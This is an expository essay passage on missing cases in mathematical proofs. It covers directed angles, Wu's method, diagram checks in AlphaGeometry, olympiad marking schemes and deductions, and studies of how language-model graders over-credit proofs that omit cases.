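Suppose A, B and C are at angles α, β and γ on the circle. The perpendicular bisector of AC passes through O in the direction (α + γ)/2, so the line CA has direction (α + γ)/2 + 90°. Similarly, CB has direction (β + γ)/2 + 90°. Therefore

∡(CA, CB) = (β − α)/2,

and the position of C has dropped out. For A at 0° and B at 80°, the directed angle is 40° for every C except A and B themselves, where one of the lines is undefined.

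The directed-angle version differs slightly from the original theorem. When C is on the short arc, the directed angle is still 40° but the ordinary angle is 140°. Lines CA and CB form both angles, and the position of C determines which one is ∠ACB. Halving directed angles is also unsafe, because if 2u = 2v modulo 180°, then u and v are either equal or 90° apart. For example, ∡(AB, AI) = ∡(AI, AC) holds both when AI bisects angle BAC and when AI is perpendicular to that bisector.

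This difference between directed and ordinary angles can make a problem false. Chen (2024), in *The 6th US Ersatz Math Olympiad Solutions and Results*, reports that Problem 3 of the USEMO was incorrect in some configurations. He missed the error while editing the problem, and nobody noticed it during the exam. In the problem, I is the centre of the circle inscribed in triangle ABC, H is the foot of the perpendicular from A to BC, and S is a certain point on line BC. The claim is that ∠AHI = ∠ISH.

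Let r be the radius of the inscribed circle, D the point where it touches BC, and h the distance from D to H. The author's solution places S on the same side of D as H, at distance r²/h from D. If h < r, H is between D and S, and the two angles are equal. If h > r, S is between D and H, so the ray from S to H points the other way and the two angles add to 180°. This happens when the angle at B or C is obtuse. In a triangle with angles of 40°, 100° and 40° at A, B and C, the two angles in the claim are about 55.6° and 124.4°. In the published version, Chen added the condition that ABC is acute.

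### Coordinates and Wu's method

In a coordinate proof, one formula covers every position of the points except those that make a denominator zero. For example, the lines y = mx and y = nx + k meet where x = k/(m − n), but this formula assumes that m ≠ n, meaning that the lines are not parallel. A coordinate proof is complete only if the writer shows that no denominator is zero or deals separately with the configurations where one is.

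Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsun developed in the 1970s, does this systematically. It writes the hypotheses and the conclusion as polynomial equations and rearranges the hypotheses so that each equation introduces one new unknown. It then divides the conclusion by these equations, multiplying the conclusion by the leading coefficients of the unknowns to avoid fractions. If the remainder is zero, the conclusion holds whenever none of those coefficients is zero. The method outputs these nondegeneracy conditions along with the proof.

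Consider the theorem that in a triangle ABC, the line through the midpoint M of AB parallel to BC meets AC at its midpoint. Take A = (0, 0), B = (2b, 0) and C = (2c, 2d), so M = (b, 0), and let N = (x, y) be the point where the line meets AC. The hypotheses are

dx − cy = 0 (N is on AC),

d(x − b) − (c − b)y = 0 (MN is parallel to BC),

and the conclusion is x = c and y = d. Subtracting the first equation from the second eliminates x and leaves

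b(y − d) = 0.

This equation contains only y, with coefficient b. The equation for AC then introduces x, with coefficient d. Dividing x − c by both equations gives

bd(x − c) = b(dx − cy) + c·b(y − d).

The hypotheses make the right side zero, so y = d if b ≠ 0, and x = c if d ≠ 0 as well. The first condition means that A and B are different points, and the second means that C is not on the line AB. Both conditions hold in any triangle, and the theorem needs them. If A, B and C are on one line, every point N on that line satisfies the two hypotheses. If A and B coincide, M coincides with them, and the line through M parallel to BC is AC itself.

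The method can also output conditions that the theorem doesn't need. Eliminating y first gives bd(x − c) = 0, and the other equation then introduces y with coefficient c. This adds the condition c ≠ 0, which excludes triangles with a right angle at A even though the theorem holds for them. The extra condition comes only from the order of elimination. A user has to work out what each condition means, then check whether the hypotheses guarantee it, whether the excluded case needs its own proof, or whether the theorem is false there.

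Polynomial equations alone can't express that a point lies between two others or inside an angle. If a theorem is true for some positions and false for others, the basic algebraic method can't prove it, because the equations describe all the positions at once.

### Facts read from a numerical diagram

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, combines a language model that proposes extra points with a symbolic engine that derives facts by fixed rules. Its rules for equal angles use directed angles, but some rules still need to know how the points lie. In proofs by its successor, these needs appear as explicit diagram checks, which Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, list as three kinds of statement:

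- `sameclock`: two triples of points turn in the same direction;
- `noverlap`: two points are different;
- `lessthan`: one length is smaller than another.

The engine needs `lessthan` for a congruence rule about triangles that share two sides and an angle not between them. These measurements don't always determine the triangle. If the angle at A is 30°, AB = 10 and BC = 6, then AC can be about 5.3 or about 12.0. If BC is longer than AB, only one triangle is possible.

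The program checks these statements in a diagram with numerical coordinates. For problems with no simple order of construction, AlphaGeometry2 starts from a rough placement of the points and adjusts the coordinates until the problem's conditions hold. Chervonyi and colleagues found diagrams for 43 of 44 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems this way. The adjustment includes a penalty that grows as two distinct points approach each other. This penalty helps produce a usable diagram, but it favours generic diagrams, so degenerate configurations rarely appear even when the hypotheses allow them.

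A proof that relies on facts checked in a diagram, such as whether a point lies inside a triangle, holds for every diagram that satisfies the hypotheses and gives the same results on those checks. Sometimes this includes every allowed diagram. For example, the three altitudes of an acute triangle always meet inside it, though checking one acute triangle doesn't prove this. If the hypotheses allow a different result on some check, the proof has skipped a case. AlphaGeometry2 states its checks explicitly, so a reader can at least see which facts to verify. The system solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and those solutions may rely on such checks.

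Engines are stricter about exact relations. *Newclid* (2024), a replacement for AlphaGeometry's engine, requires a symbolic reason to record that a point lies on a line or circle, even when the coordinates agree. Rounding error rarely makes two well-separated points look identical, but it can make a point that narrowly misses a circle appear to lie on it. A point may also lie exactly on a circle in one diagram and not in others.

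Coinciding points can be useful in a proof. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to show that X is on a circle. It may be easier to define a second point X′ as an intersection of a with the circle and prove that X′ is on b. Since a and b meet only once, X′ = X. The original AlphaGeometry could not handle two names for one point, but AlphaGeometry2 can, and so can the prover in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025). The argument still depends on the nondegeneracy condition that a and b are different lines. It also depends on which intersection is chosen as X′, because a line can meet a circle at two points.

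More recent work still relies on diagrams. The system in *Euclid-Omni* (2026) takes relations such as `SameSide`, which places two points on the same side of a line, directly from the diagram, but relations between lengths or angles must come from the problem or from a theorem. The paper defends this as how people reason about geometry. That is a fair description, but the same reasoning leads a writer with the usual textbook diagram to ∠ACB = x + y.

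### Conditions missing from the statement

A prover that works without a diagram needs the statement to include every condition. In *MechGeo*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 translate geometry problems for the proof assistant Lean, and a second component, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to prove or refute each translation. It proved the translations of 29 of 43 past IMO problems and refuted the other 14 with explicit counterexamples. Most of the 14 lacked a nondegeneracy condition or a condition on the order of points. After experts repaired the statements, the system proved all 14.

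In one example, from the 2007 IMO, ABCD is a parallelogram and a line through A meets DC at F and the line BC at G. Another point, E, lies on the circle through B, C and D and is equally far from F, G and C. The task is to prove that the line through A bisects ∠DAB. The counterexample places D at 0, A at 1/5, F and G at 1/2, and B and C at 1, all on the x-axis, with E above them at (3/4, 1). This is not an ordinary parallelogram, since AB and DC have different lengths, but it satisfies a definition that requires only parallel sides. Because B and C coincide, G is also collinear with them. The line through A is the x-axis, which makes an angle of 180° with AD and 0° with AB, so it does not bisect ∠DAB. Adding the condition that A, B and C are not collinear repaired the statement.

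In a problem from a different benchmark, the translation omitted the condition that a circle touches two sides of a triangle between their endpoints. It therefore allowed the circle to touch the extensions of those sides outside the triangle, in which case the conclusion fails.

People also have trouble spotting such omissions. Three experts reviewed 200 translated statements from a wider set of problems and accepted 157 by majority vote as faithful to the originals. The prover then refuted 22 of those 157, or 14%. Shen and colleagues attribute the refutations to degeneracy and order errors that the experts had missed. These errors were in the statements rather than in proofs, but someone checking a proof has to think of the same unusual diagrams.

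### How contest markers treat the diagram

Contest markers often forgive a proof that covers only one diagram. The sample marking scheme in *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) for an easy geometry problem from the 2019 USEMO deducts no points for configuration issues, such as failing to use directed angles. A solution that works only for the arrangement in the contestant's drawing can therefore earn all 7 points.

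The marking scheme for a problem from India's Regional Mathematical Olympiad, circulated as *RMO 2025 Official Solutions and marking schemes* (2025), is stricter because the theorem is false for some triangles that the diagram doesn't show. Let ABC be an acute triangle with AB < AC whose altitudes meet at H. Let R be the radius of the circle through A, B and C, and let M be the midpoint of the shorter arc BC. The task is to prove that if MH = R, then the angle at A is 60°.

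The equation MH = R is not enough by itself. Whenever the angle at A is acute, a calculation with the circle's centre at the origin gives

MH² − R² = R²(1 − 2 cos A)(1 + 4 cos B cos C).

The first bracket is zero only at A = 60°. In an acute triangle, cos B and cos C are both positive, so the second bracket is greater than 1 and the theorem follows. But the second bracket can be zero if B is obtuse. For example, a triangle with A = 36°, B = 108° and C = 36° has MH = R, although A is not 60°.

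The first official solution uses acuteness to identify M as the centre of the circle through B, H and C. M and the centre both lie on the perpendicular bisector of BC at distance R from H. Two points on that line can be at distance R from H. If H is on the same side of BC as A, at most one of them can be on the other side. M and the centre are both on the other side, so they coincide. In the triangle with angles 36°, 108° and 36°, H is on the same side of BC as M, and M and the centre are different points.

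An otherwise complete solution to this 17-point problem loses 7 points if it completely ignores what goes wrong in the obtuse case. It loses 3 if it constructs a point such as the centre of the circle through B, H and C and identifies it with M only by marking both on the same side of BC in the diagram. But it loses nothing for stating without proof that M and H lie on opposite sides of BC. The markers want contestants to show they know the position matters, but don't require a proof when the position is easy to verify.

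By that standard, o4-mini's inscribed angle proof has a serious gap. A contestant can usually cite the inscribed angle theorem in a longer argument without going through its cases, but a proof of the theorem itself has to include them.

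## How many marks does a missing case cost?

In olympiad marking, an otherwise complete proof usually loses 0, 1 or 2 of its 7 points for a missing case. But if the missing case contains most of the problem, the rest of the proof may earn no points. The best evidence comes from the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), a contest for high-school students, because it publishes its marking schemes every year.

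### Solved or not solved

According to Chen's guidance for people who write marking schemes, most olympiad schemes sort solutions into two groups. A solution that essentially solves the problem gets 5 to 7 points, and any other solution gets 0 to 2. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare. *The 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad* (Chen, 2025) reports 834 scores, from 139 contestants on six problems, and only 5 of them were a 3 or a 4. The gap keeps a contestant's total close to seven times the number of problems solved, so nobody can use partial credit to overtake a rival who solved more problems.

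A marking scheme typically lists the progress that earns points, the observations that earn nothing, and the deductions. Points for progress go to contestants who didn't solve the problem, and deductions apply to those who did, so the points for proving a step don't have to equal the deduction for omitting it. In Chen's example of a proof by induction, a contestant who proves everything except the base case may lose 1 point and score 6, while one who proves only the base case may score 0.

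*Contest Rules FAQs* (2024), an unofficial guide on Chen's website, describes the traditional scale at the USAMO and the IMO. A 6 is for a tiny slip that the contestant could repair, and a 5 is for a small gap or mistake that isn't central. Work on special cases scores 0.

### What decides the size of the deduction

A marker has to judge whether the missing case is trivial, whether the proof's method already covers it, and whether the difficulty of the problem lies there. Problem 1 of the 2025 USEMO involves all three. It asks for every real number λ such that, for some integer n ≥ 2, the coefficients of

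(X − λ)(X − λ²)…(X − λⁿ)

form an arithmetic progression, read from the highest power down. The only answer is λ = −1. It works with n = 2, where the product is X² − 1 and the coefficients are 1, 0 and −1.

One official solution uses Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than sign changes in its coefficients. An arithmetic progression changes sign at most once, so the product has at most one positive root. But if n ≥ 4 and λ is not −1, 0 or 1, then λ² and λ⁴ are distinct positive roots. This contradiction is the main idea of the proof, and it leaves four small cases.

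- If λ = 0, the coefficients are 1, 0, 0 and so on, which is not an arithmetic progression.
- If λ = 1, the coefficients begin with 1, a negative number and a positive number, so they go down and then up.
- If n = 2, the condition on the coefficients becomes (λ + 1)(λ² + λ + 1) = 0, whose only real solution is −1.
- If n = 3, it requires (λ⁴ − 1)(λ² + λ + 1) = 0, whose only real solutions are −1 and 1.

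Under Chen's published scheme, a solution that fails to rule out λ = 0 or λ = 1 loses 1 point. One that misses n = 2 or n = 3 loses 2, and one with both kinds of omission still loses only 2. A solution that misses larger values of n doesn't count as complete. This order makes sense because λ = 0 and λ = 1 can be ruled out by glancing at the coefficients, while n = 2 and n = 3 need a short calculation that the main argument doesn't cover. A solution that misses the larger values of n lacks the main argument itself.

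Another official solution multiplies the product by X − 1 and compares two coefficients of the result. This argument covers every n, including n = 2 and n = 3, so a contestant who uses it has no separate small cases to forget. Whether a case needs separate treatment depends on the proof as well as the theorem.

In the second solution, the comparison produces an equation with the factor 1 + λ + … + λⁿ on both sides. A contestant who cancels this factor without justifying that it is nonzero also loses 1 point. For real λ, the factor is zero only if λ = −1 and n is odd. The contestant loses the point even though this skipped case contains no value of λ other than the known answer.

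### Half of the integers for no points

The number of objects in a case is a poor guide to how many marks it is worth. A 2021 USEMO problem asks for all integers n ≥ 1 such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n positive divisors. The answers are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32. In the scheme that Chen reproduces, proving that no odd n > 1 works earns 0 points, although half of the positive integers are odd.

The proof for odd n uses the fact that a number with an odd number of divisors is a perfect square, and so leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4. For n ≥ 2, 2ⁿ − 1 leaves remainder 3, so it is not a square. The argument doesn't apply at n = 1, where 2¹ − 1 = 1 is a square and has exactly one divisor. A contestant who claims that all odd n fail is therefore wrong and misses the solution n = 1, but under the scheme loses no marks if this is the only error in the answer.

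The powers of 2 contain a more surprising exception. For example,

2⁸ − 1 = (2 + 1)(2² + 1)(2⁴ + 1) = 3 · 5 · 17.

Three different primes give 2³ = 8 divisors, as required. The next two factors of this kind, 257 and 65,537, are also prime, so n = 16 and n = 32 work too. The one after that is 2³² + 1 = 641 · 6,700,417, so 2⁶⁴ − 1 is a product of seven different primes and has 128 divisors instead of 64. A contestant who claims that every power of 2 works loses only 1 point if they handle the other cases correctly, even though the claim adds infinitely many wrong answers.

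A false claim can lose more marks than this. Chen (2020), in *Remarks on English*, warns contestants that they can lose all their points for one, and admits that he often stops reading when a claim is egregiously false. The deduction for the claim about powers of 2 is probably small because nothing else in the solution depends on it. If a solver used it to prove the remaining cases, deducting only one point would be hard to defend.

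### When a special case earns points

USEMO markers give partial credit for a special case only if its ideas lead to the full solution or if it is a substantial "fraction" of all the cases. The quotation marks are Chen's, and he can't mean a simple count if a proof for odd n, which covers half the cases, earns no marks.

Problem 4 of the 2025 contest asks which odd integers n ≥ 3 have a certain property involving the numbers below n that share no factor with it. The answer is all of them. A contestant who proves this only for prime n gets 1 point but remains in the "not solved" group.

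A case can also be worth many more marks. *The 6th US Ersatz Math Olympiad* (Chen, 2024) gives the marking scheme for a problem about a rectangle whose corners (x₁, y₁), …, (x₄, y₄) have positive integer coordinates. The least common multiple of the two coordinates is the same number k at every corner, and the task is to prove that x₁x₂x₃x₄ is a perfect square.

For each prime p that divides k, the official solution lets pᵐ be the highest power of p dividing k. At every corner, pᵐ must divide at least one of the two coordinates. The proof then splits into cases according to how many of the four x-coordinates are multiples of pᵐ.

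- If there are at least three, then all four are, because x₁ + x₃ = x₂ + x₄. This case is easy.
- If there are exactly two, the same equation shows that p divides the other two x-coordinates equally often.
- If there is at most one, then at least three y-coordinates are multiples of pᵐ. This case also needs an equation that expresses the right angle at a corner.

In each case, p divides x₁x₂x₃x₄ an even number of times. The cases cover every possibility because the number of suitable x-coordinates is between 0 and 4.

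Solving either of the last two cases earns 2 points, and so does writing down the three key equations. A contestant who solves one of these cases and writes down the equations gets 5, so a solution with no argument for one of the main cases can still count as essentially solved. This is more generous than the 2025 scheme for λ, which gives 5 points to a solution that misses n = 2 or n = 3. In the rectangle scheme, the equations seem to count as the main idea and the second case as another use of them.

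Geometry proofs can also miss a case. Problem 2 of the 2025 contest can be solved by the method of moving points, in which the solver lets one point move and proves that two other objects always agree by checking enough positions. Chen's suggested scheme gives 5 points to a proof that omits one required position, if that position is a degenerate one from a long list and the rest of the proof is correct. It deducts no points for configuration issues that directed angles would resolve.

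These are the conventions of one contest. Chen notes that standards for partial credit and small errors vary dramatically between countries and competitions, and that the IMO gives more credit for incomplete work. Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, complains in *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024) that more IMO schemes now divide the 7 points into chunks and add them up. In a purely additive scheme, a solution that misses a case loses exactly the marks that case would have earned on its own.

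He objects that contestants learn to hunt for such chunks, for instance by solving n = 1 and n = 2 with no intention of solving the problem. He cites a point at the 2018 IMO for proving that a certain number can't be zero. Defenders of additive marking usually argue that it is less discouraging for contestants who solve few problems, and he grudgingly accepts this argument for the easiest problem of each day.

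### Marking schemes written by a model

Ma and colleagues applied these conventions to automated grading when they built ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written proofs graded by experts. They based the instructions for their scheme-writing model on Chen's three lists. To choose that model, they had o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write schemes for 18 problems. Two experts rated the schemes from 0 to 3 and preferred Gemini's. On a further 36 problems, the experts slightly preferred the schemes Gemini wrote without examples to those it wrote with USEMO schemes as examples.

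The rating scale is lenient about missing cases. A scheme gets a 3 if it is as good as an expert's, and a 2 if it is mostly correct but could improve in details such as "inclusion of corner cases". In the second round, both experts gave 35 of 36 schemes a 2 or a 3. The published count combines 2s and 3s, so it doesn't show how many schemes lacked corner cases. It is also unclear how many lacked them among the roughly 85% of final schemes that experts judged reasonable and of high quality.

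When a marking scheme has no entry for a missing case, the grader has to decide how many marks to deduct. The scheme for the USAMO 2025 polynomial problem has a general entry, "-1pt for minor gaps", but the grader still has to judge whether a gap is minor.

The experts also noticed that Gemini's schemes usually awarded points for steps in the official solution and made little allowance for other approaches. This can hide missing cases. A scheme based only on the second solution to the λ problem would not need to mention n = 2 and n = 3, because that solution doesn't require separate treatment of them. A grader using that scheme could find the main idea in a proof by Descartes' rule and see no instruction to check small n.

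To guard against this, Chen recommends that the person in charge of a problem list common omissions in otherwise complete solutions, then test the draft scheme on randomly chosen papers before marking begins. For model-written proofs, experts could similarly read a sample for each problem before the scheme is final. This would take more expert time, which automatic schemes are meant to save.

### What a pass mark does

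Many studies reduce the 7-point scale to a few levels or to pass and fail. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written solutions to olympiad problems, each with a grade from a human expert. The experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7, but the grading guidelines name only four levels:

| Label | Points | Description |
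|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | fully correct, rigorous and complete |
| Almost | 6 | almost correct, with minor errors |
| Partial | 1 | mostly incorrect, with some relevant results |
| Incorrect | 0 | completely incorrect or irrelevant |

A proof that misses n = 1 in the divisor problem would presumably be graded "Almost", since it isn't complete. A proof by Descartes' rule that misses n = 2 is harder to classify, because it would get 5 points at the USEMO and the guidelines have no grade between 1 and 6.

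Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared model graders on this benchmark and counted 6 or more as a pass. Grayzel instructed the graders to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a grader that would have given 5 had to choose between 1, a clear fail, and 6, a pass.

Suppose a model writes ten proofs. Four are complete, three would be complete except for a minor missing case, and three are wrong.

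| Proofs | Score of each | Pass at 6 or more? | Pass at 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 complete | 7 | yes | yes |
| 3 missing a minor case | 6 | yes | no |
| 3 wrong | 0 | no | no |

The model's success rate is 70% with a pass mark of 6 and 40% with a pass mark of 7. The grades are the same in both cases. The rates differ only because a pass mark of 6 counts a proof with a known gap as a success.

The choice of pass mark also matters in a real contest, though the gap is smaller. On the λ problem, 42 of the 139 USEMO contestants scored 7 and another 19 scored 6, so 30% pass at 7 and 44% at 6 or more. The results don't show why the 19 lost a point. The scheme's one-point deductions are for not showing that λ = −1 works, for not ruling out 0 and 1, and for cancelling a factor that might be zero, so missing cases probably account for many of the lost points. Only three contestants scored 4 or 5,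 so few can have lost points for missing n = 2 or n = 3.

Reporting the share of all available points avoids a pass mark but hides the same information. The ten invented proofs earn 46 of 70 points, or 65.7%. Luong and colleagues report the same percentage, 138 of 210 points on 30 advanced problems, for Gemini Deep Think, the Google DeepMind system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. That total could come from 19 complete proofs plus 5 points of partial credit, or from 23 proofs with 6 points each and none complete. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the individual scores are still needed to tell how many theorems the system proved.

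Even a solution labelled "Almost" may fall short of a pass mark of 6. Luong and colleagues say that IMO-GradingBench has roughly equal numbers of solutions under each label, so about half should be "Correct" or "Almost". But Grayzel's figures imply that experts gave only 341 of the 1,000 solutions at least 6 points. Some "Almost" solutions must therefore have scored below 6, unless the groups are much less equal than described. Two studies of the same proofs could report different success rates if one uses the labels and the other the points.

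### Should a proof with a minor gap pass?

Partial credit is reasonable in a contest. USEMO contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, and the aim is to find out who can solve them. Someone who finds the main idea for the λ problem but forgets to rule out λ = 0 has shown almost everything the problem was meant to test, so giving that solution the same score as a blank page would make the ranking less informative.

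Partial credit also helps when someone has to choose among imperfect proofs. Without it, a proof with one missing case gets the same "incorrect" mark as one that is wrong throughout. Ma and colleagues generated 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had o3-based graders pick the best one. Experts gave the proofs picked by a grader with a 0-to-7 scale an average of 4.14, against 2.48 for those picked by a correct-or-incorrect grader. The best possible choices would have averaged 4.62. The finer scale may not explain the whole difference, because the 0-to-7 grader also had a reference solution, a marking scheme and five attempts at each score.

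The argument changes when someone wants to use the theorem, because they need to know which cases the proof covers. A reader who trusts the claim that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors whenever n is a power of 2 will be wrong at n = 64 and at every later power. They can't learn this from the one-point deduction, since a contestant can also get a 6 for forgetting to check a true and trivial case.

Contest markers can reasonably deduct only a few marks for a missing case, partly because the organisers already have a complete solution, so the gap casts no doubt on the theorem. With a new theorem, the proof may be the only reason to believe the statement, and the statement may be false in the missing case. A marker who calls that case minor is assuming that the statement holds there.

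A 6 traditionally means a slip that the contestant could repair, and a contest marker has to guess whether the contestant could have done so. Outside contests, it seems better to ask the language model for the repair, since it is usually still available. When Lemmata asked o3-mini-high about n = 2 in the Putnam problem, the model produced the missing argument. A proof repaired this way deserves a 7. If the model can't repair the proof, the gap may not have been minor, and nobody should use the theorem until someone has proved it.

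## Why do model graders overlook a case that was never written?

A marking scheme can set the penalty for a missing case, but the grader still has to detect the omission. Model graders may fail to do so because of how they process a proof, the information they have about the problem, what they reward, or how they convert a fault into a score. Most of the evidence covers grading in general and counts all kinds of faults together, so it can make an explanation more or less plausible but doesn't show how often graders catch an omitted case.

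### Every line can be true

Here is a faulty proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 3 for every integer n.

1. If n = 3q, then n³ − n = n(n² − 1) is a multiple of 3.
2. If n = 3q + 1, then n − 1 = 3q, so n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1) is a multiple of 3.
3. So n³ − n is a multiple of 3 for every integer n.

The proof has no branch for n = 3q + 2, which covers 2, 5, 8 and so on. A grader that only checks whether each line is true will pass all three, because line 3 is the theorem and the theorem is true. The error is the word "So", since line 3 doesn't follow from the first two lines. To catch it, the grader has to list the possible remainders, which the proof never does.

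Looking for a counterexample doesn't help either, because the claim is true. It would help with the false claim that n² − n is always a multiple of 3. Since n² − n = n(n − 1), the same two branches work, but n = 2 gives 2, which is not a multiple of 3. Contest problems nearly always ask for proofs of true statements, so a grader can rarely find a missing case by testing the final claim.

A missing case is easier to find when the proof doesn't state how it splits into cases, because some line then fails for the objects the proof missed, whereas a list of cases that stops too early contains no such line. In o3-mini-high's Putnam proof, where the split is unstated, the claim that 3bⁿ is a multiple of 8 can fail at n = 2, and a grader that tries n = 2 there can see the problem.

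Grading instructions may encourage graders to check only what is written. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) prints a prompt named after ProofGrader, the grader that Ma and colleagues built. The prompt mentions that the proof may contain "errors, omissions, or unclear steps", but the grader's task is to identify "logical errors, incorrect steps, or unclear reasoning", a list that does not include omissions.

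Qu and colleagues' grader instructions contain the same second list. They also allow credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it. This rule catches an unsupported claim that one case is analogous to another, but it doesn't apply to a case the proof never mentions. The wording is weak evidence that a grader would overlook the omission, though, because a capable grader may count a missing case as a logical error.

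Changing a grader's instructions may not change its grades much. In *QEDBENCH*, judges graded the same university-level proofs with two rubrics, and the stricter one penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. With the stricter rubric, the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed fell only from 38.0% to 34.4%, and the share that Llama 4 Maverick passed fell from 74.8% to 72.1%. These rubrics differed in which methods were acceptable, so an instruction to list the cases might change the grades more.

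Careless reading doesn't seem to be the main problem, because a second look barely helped o3 when Ma and colleagues tried it. The model graded each proof, criticised its own grading and then gave a final score. Its average distance from the experts' score was 1.11 points at first, 1.06 after the criticism and 1.06 at the end. A second look doesn't give the model a list of the cases the proof should contain.

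Graders can also miss a false problem statement when they assume it is true, because they are then unlikely to look for a case where it fails. One algebra problem in *QEDBENCH* asks for a proof of something false, and nearly every judge gave 0.9 out of 1 to solutions that "proved" it with invented facts. For the minimum spanning tree problem with one false implication, DeepSeek-V3 accepted a solver's counterexample as correct but gave the solution only 0.75 because the solution didn't prove the equivalence as stated.

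### The grader may not know which cases to expect

A grader can find the necessary cases by solving the problem itself, or read them in a reference solution or marking scheme. Ma and colleagues varied what they gave six graders and compared their scores with experts' scores. The table shows the average difference on the 0-to-7 scale. A positive number means the grader gave more credit than the experts did.

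| Grader | Proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Given only the proof, every grader scored too high, by about one point for o3 and GPT-5 and by more than two and a half for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. A marking scheme removed most of the excess. With both documents, o3's average difference from the experts was almost zero, but only because scores that were too high and too low cancelled out. Its average absolute difference was still 0.96 points, down from 1.68 with only the proof. An error of that size is about as large as the deduction for forgetting a trivial case.

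Ma and colleagues also found that graders do poorly on problems they can't solve. On problems where o3 scored at most 2 points as a solver, it over-credited proofs by an average of 1.4 points when grading without other documents. This fits the idea that a grader without a solution can't identify what a complete proof should contain.

However, most of the over-crediting was on bad proofs. For proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 without the extra documents gave 1.7 points too many on average. For proofs worth 5 to 7, the documents raised its grades by 0.8 points. A proof with one minor missing case usually belongs to the second group. Not knowing the solution is therefore a better explanation for why graders accept bad proofs than for why they overlook one missing case in a good proof.

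The documents can still expose a gap that covers most of a problem. One example is Problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam Competition, which is about independent random variables X₁, X₂ and so on. Each equals 1 with probability p, −1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The question is for which p the sum

a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ

is at least as likely to be 0 as to be any other number, for every choice of n and of the integers a₁, …, aₙ. The answer is p ≤ 1/4.

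A proof written by o3 relied on an inequality about log-concavity. A list of probabilities is log-concave if the square of each entry is at least the product of its two neighbours, with no gaps between the nonzero entries. When the grader had both documents, it detected that the inequality fails when a coefficient is larger than 1 in absolute value, and gave the proof 1 point. Without them, it labelled the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points.

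The failure is easy to check. If a₁ = 1, the probabilities of −1, 0 and 1 are p, 1 − 2p and p, which form a log-concave list for p ≤ 1/3. If a₁ = 2, the probabilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are

p, 0, 1 − 2p, 0, p,

and 0² is less than p(1 − 2p) for p between 0 and 1/2.

The larger coefficients also change the answer. Sums of independent variables inherit log-concavity, so when all the coefficients are 1 or −1, every p up to 1/3 works. But take p = 0.3 with coefficients 1 and 2. The sum is 0 only if both variables are 0, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The sum is 1 with probability

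0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.21,

so 1 is more likely than 0. An argument that works only for coefficients of size at most 1 has missed the part of the problem that determines the answer.

The table also shows that adding a reference solution to a marking scheme raised every grader's average score, by between 0.3 and 0.8 points. This improved o3's match with the experts but increased the average difference for the other five graders. Graders may fill in missing cases from the reference solution without flagging the omission, but the experiment doesn't test this, and the extra text could raise scores for other reasons.

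A grading scheme's benefit also depends on its details, because it can direct a grader to a missing case only if it lists that case. When Ma and colleagues replaced the original schemes with new ones from the same model and prompt, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points, and it over-credited proofs by 0.22 points on average. Some increase in error was likely because the experts had graded with the original schemes.

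### Proofs that resemble the marking scheme

ProofGrader runs o3 five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme, then combines the scores. To find out why it still made mistakes, Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions where at least two of the five scores differed from the experts' score by two or more points.

One pattern they found is "appearance-of-completeness", in which a solution scores well despite a false central claim because it has the sections, lemmas and final condition that the scheme leads the grader to expect. On a problem from the 2025 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad (APMO), o3 rewrote a key condition incorrectly and concluded that a whole range of pairs (a, b) always satisfied the constraint. ProofGrader gave the solution too much credit because the rest of it had the expected structure.

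A second pattern is closer to an omission. For a 2023 APMO problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an elaborate argument that assigned heights to points but never checked that certain paths don't cross or that the resulting order is consistent. The proof depends on both facts, but ProofGrader rewarded its overall structure without verifying either one.

Checkpoint grading may make a grader more likely to overlook a missing case. Qu and colleagues asked their grader to list the checkpoints a proof had earned and the deductions that applied, and to show how these added up to the score. If a proof contains every step on the scheme's list and the scheme has no deduction for a missing case, the score comes to 7 and the grader has no obvious place to record the gap.

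The 48 proofs with planted errors from Ospanov and colleagues' study test this explanation better, because they resemble the official solutions by design. The errors matched mark deductions in the marking schemes. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and weights large disagreements more than small ones. The two human annotators reached 0.76. The best model reached 0.69 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and no model exceeded 0.53 without them.

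Ospanov and colleagues conclude that the extra documents generally help. But in their data, the documents also led many graders to give higher scores, while Ma and colleagues found the opposite. Both studies included GPT-5, and the table shows its average difference from the human scores.

| Proofs graded by GPT-5 | Proof only | With reference and scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts written by models (Ma and colleagues) | +1.03 | +0.30 |
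| Correct solutions with planted errors (Ospanov and colleagues) | −0.87 | +0.98 |

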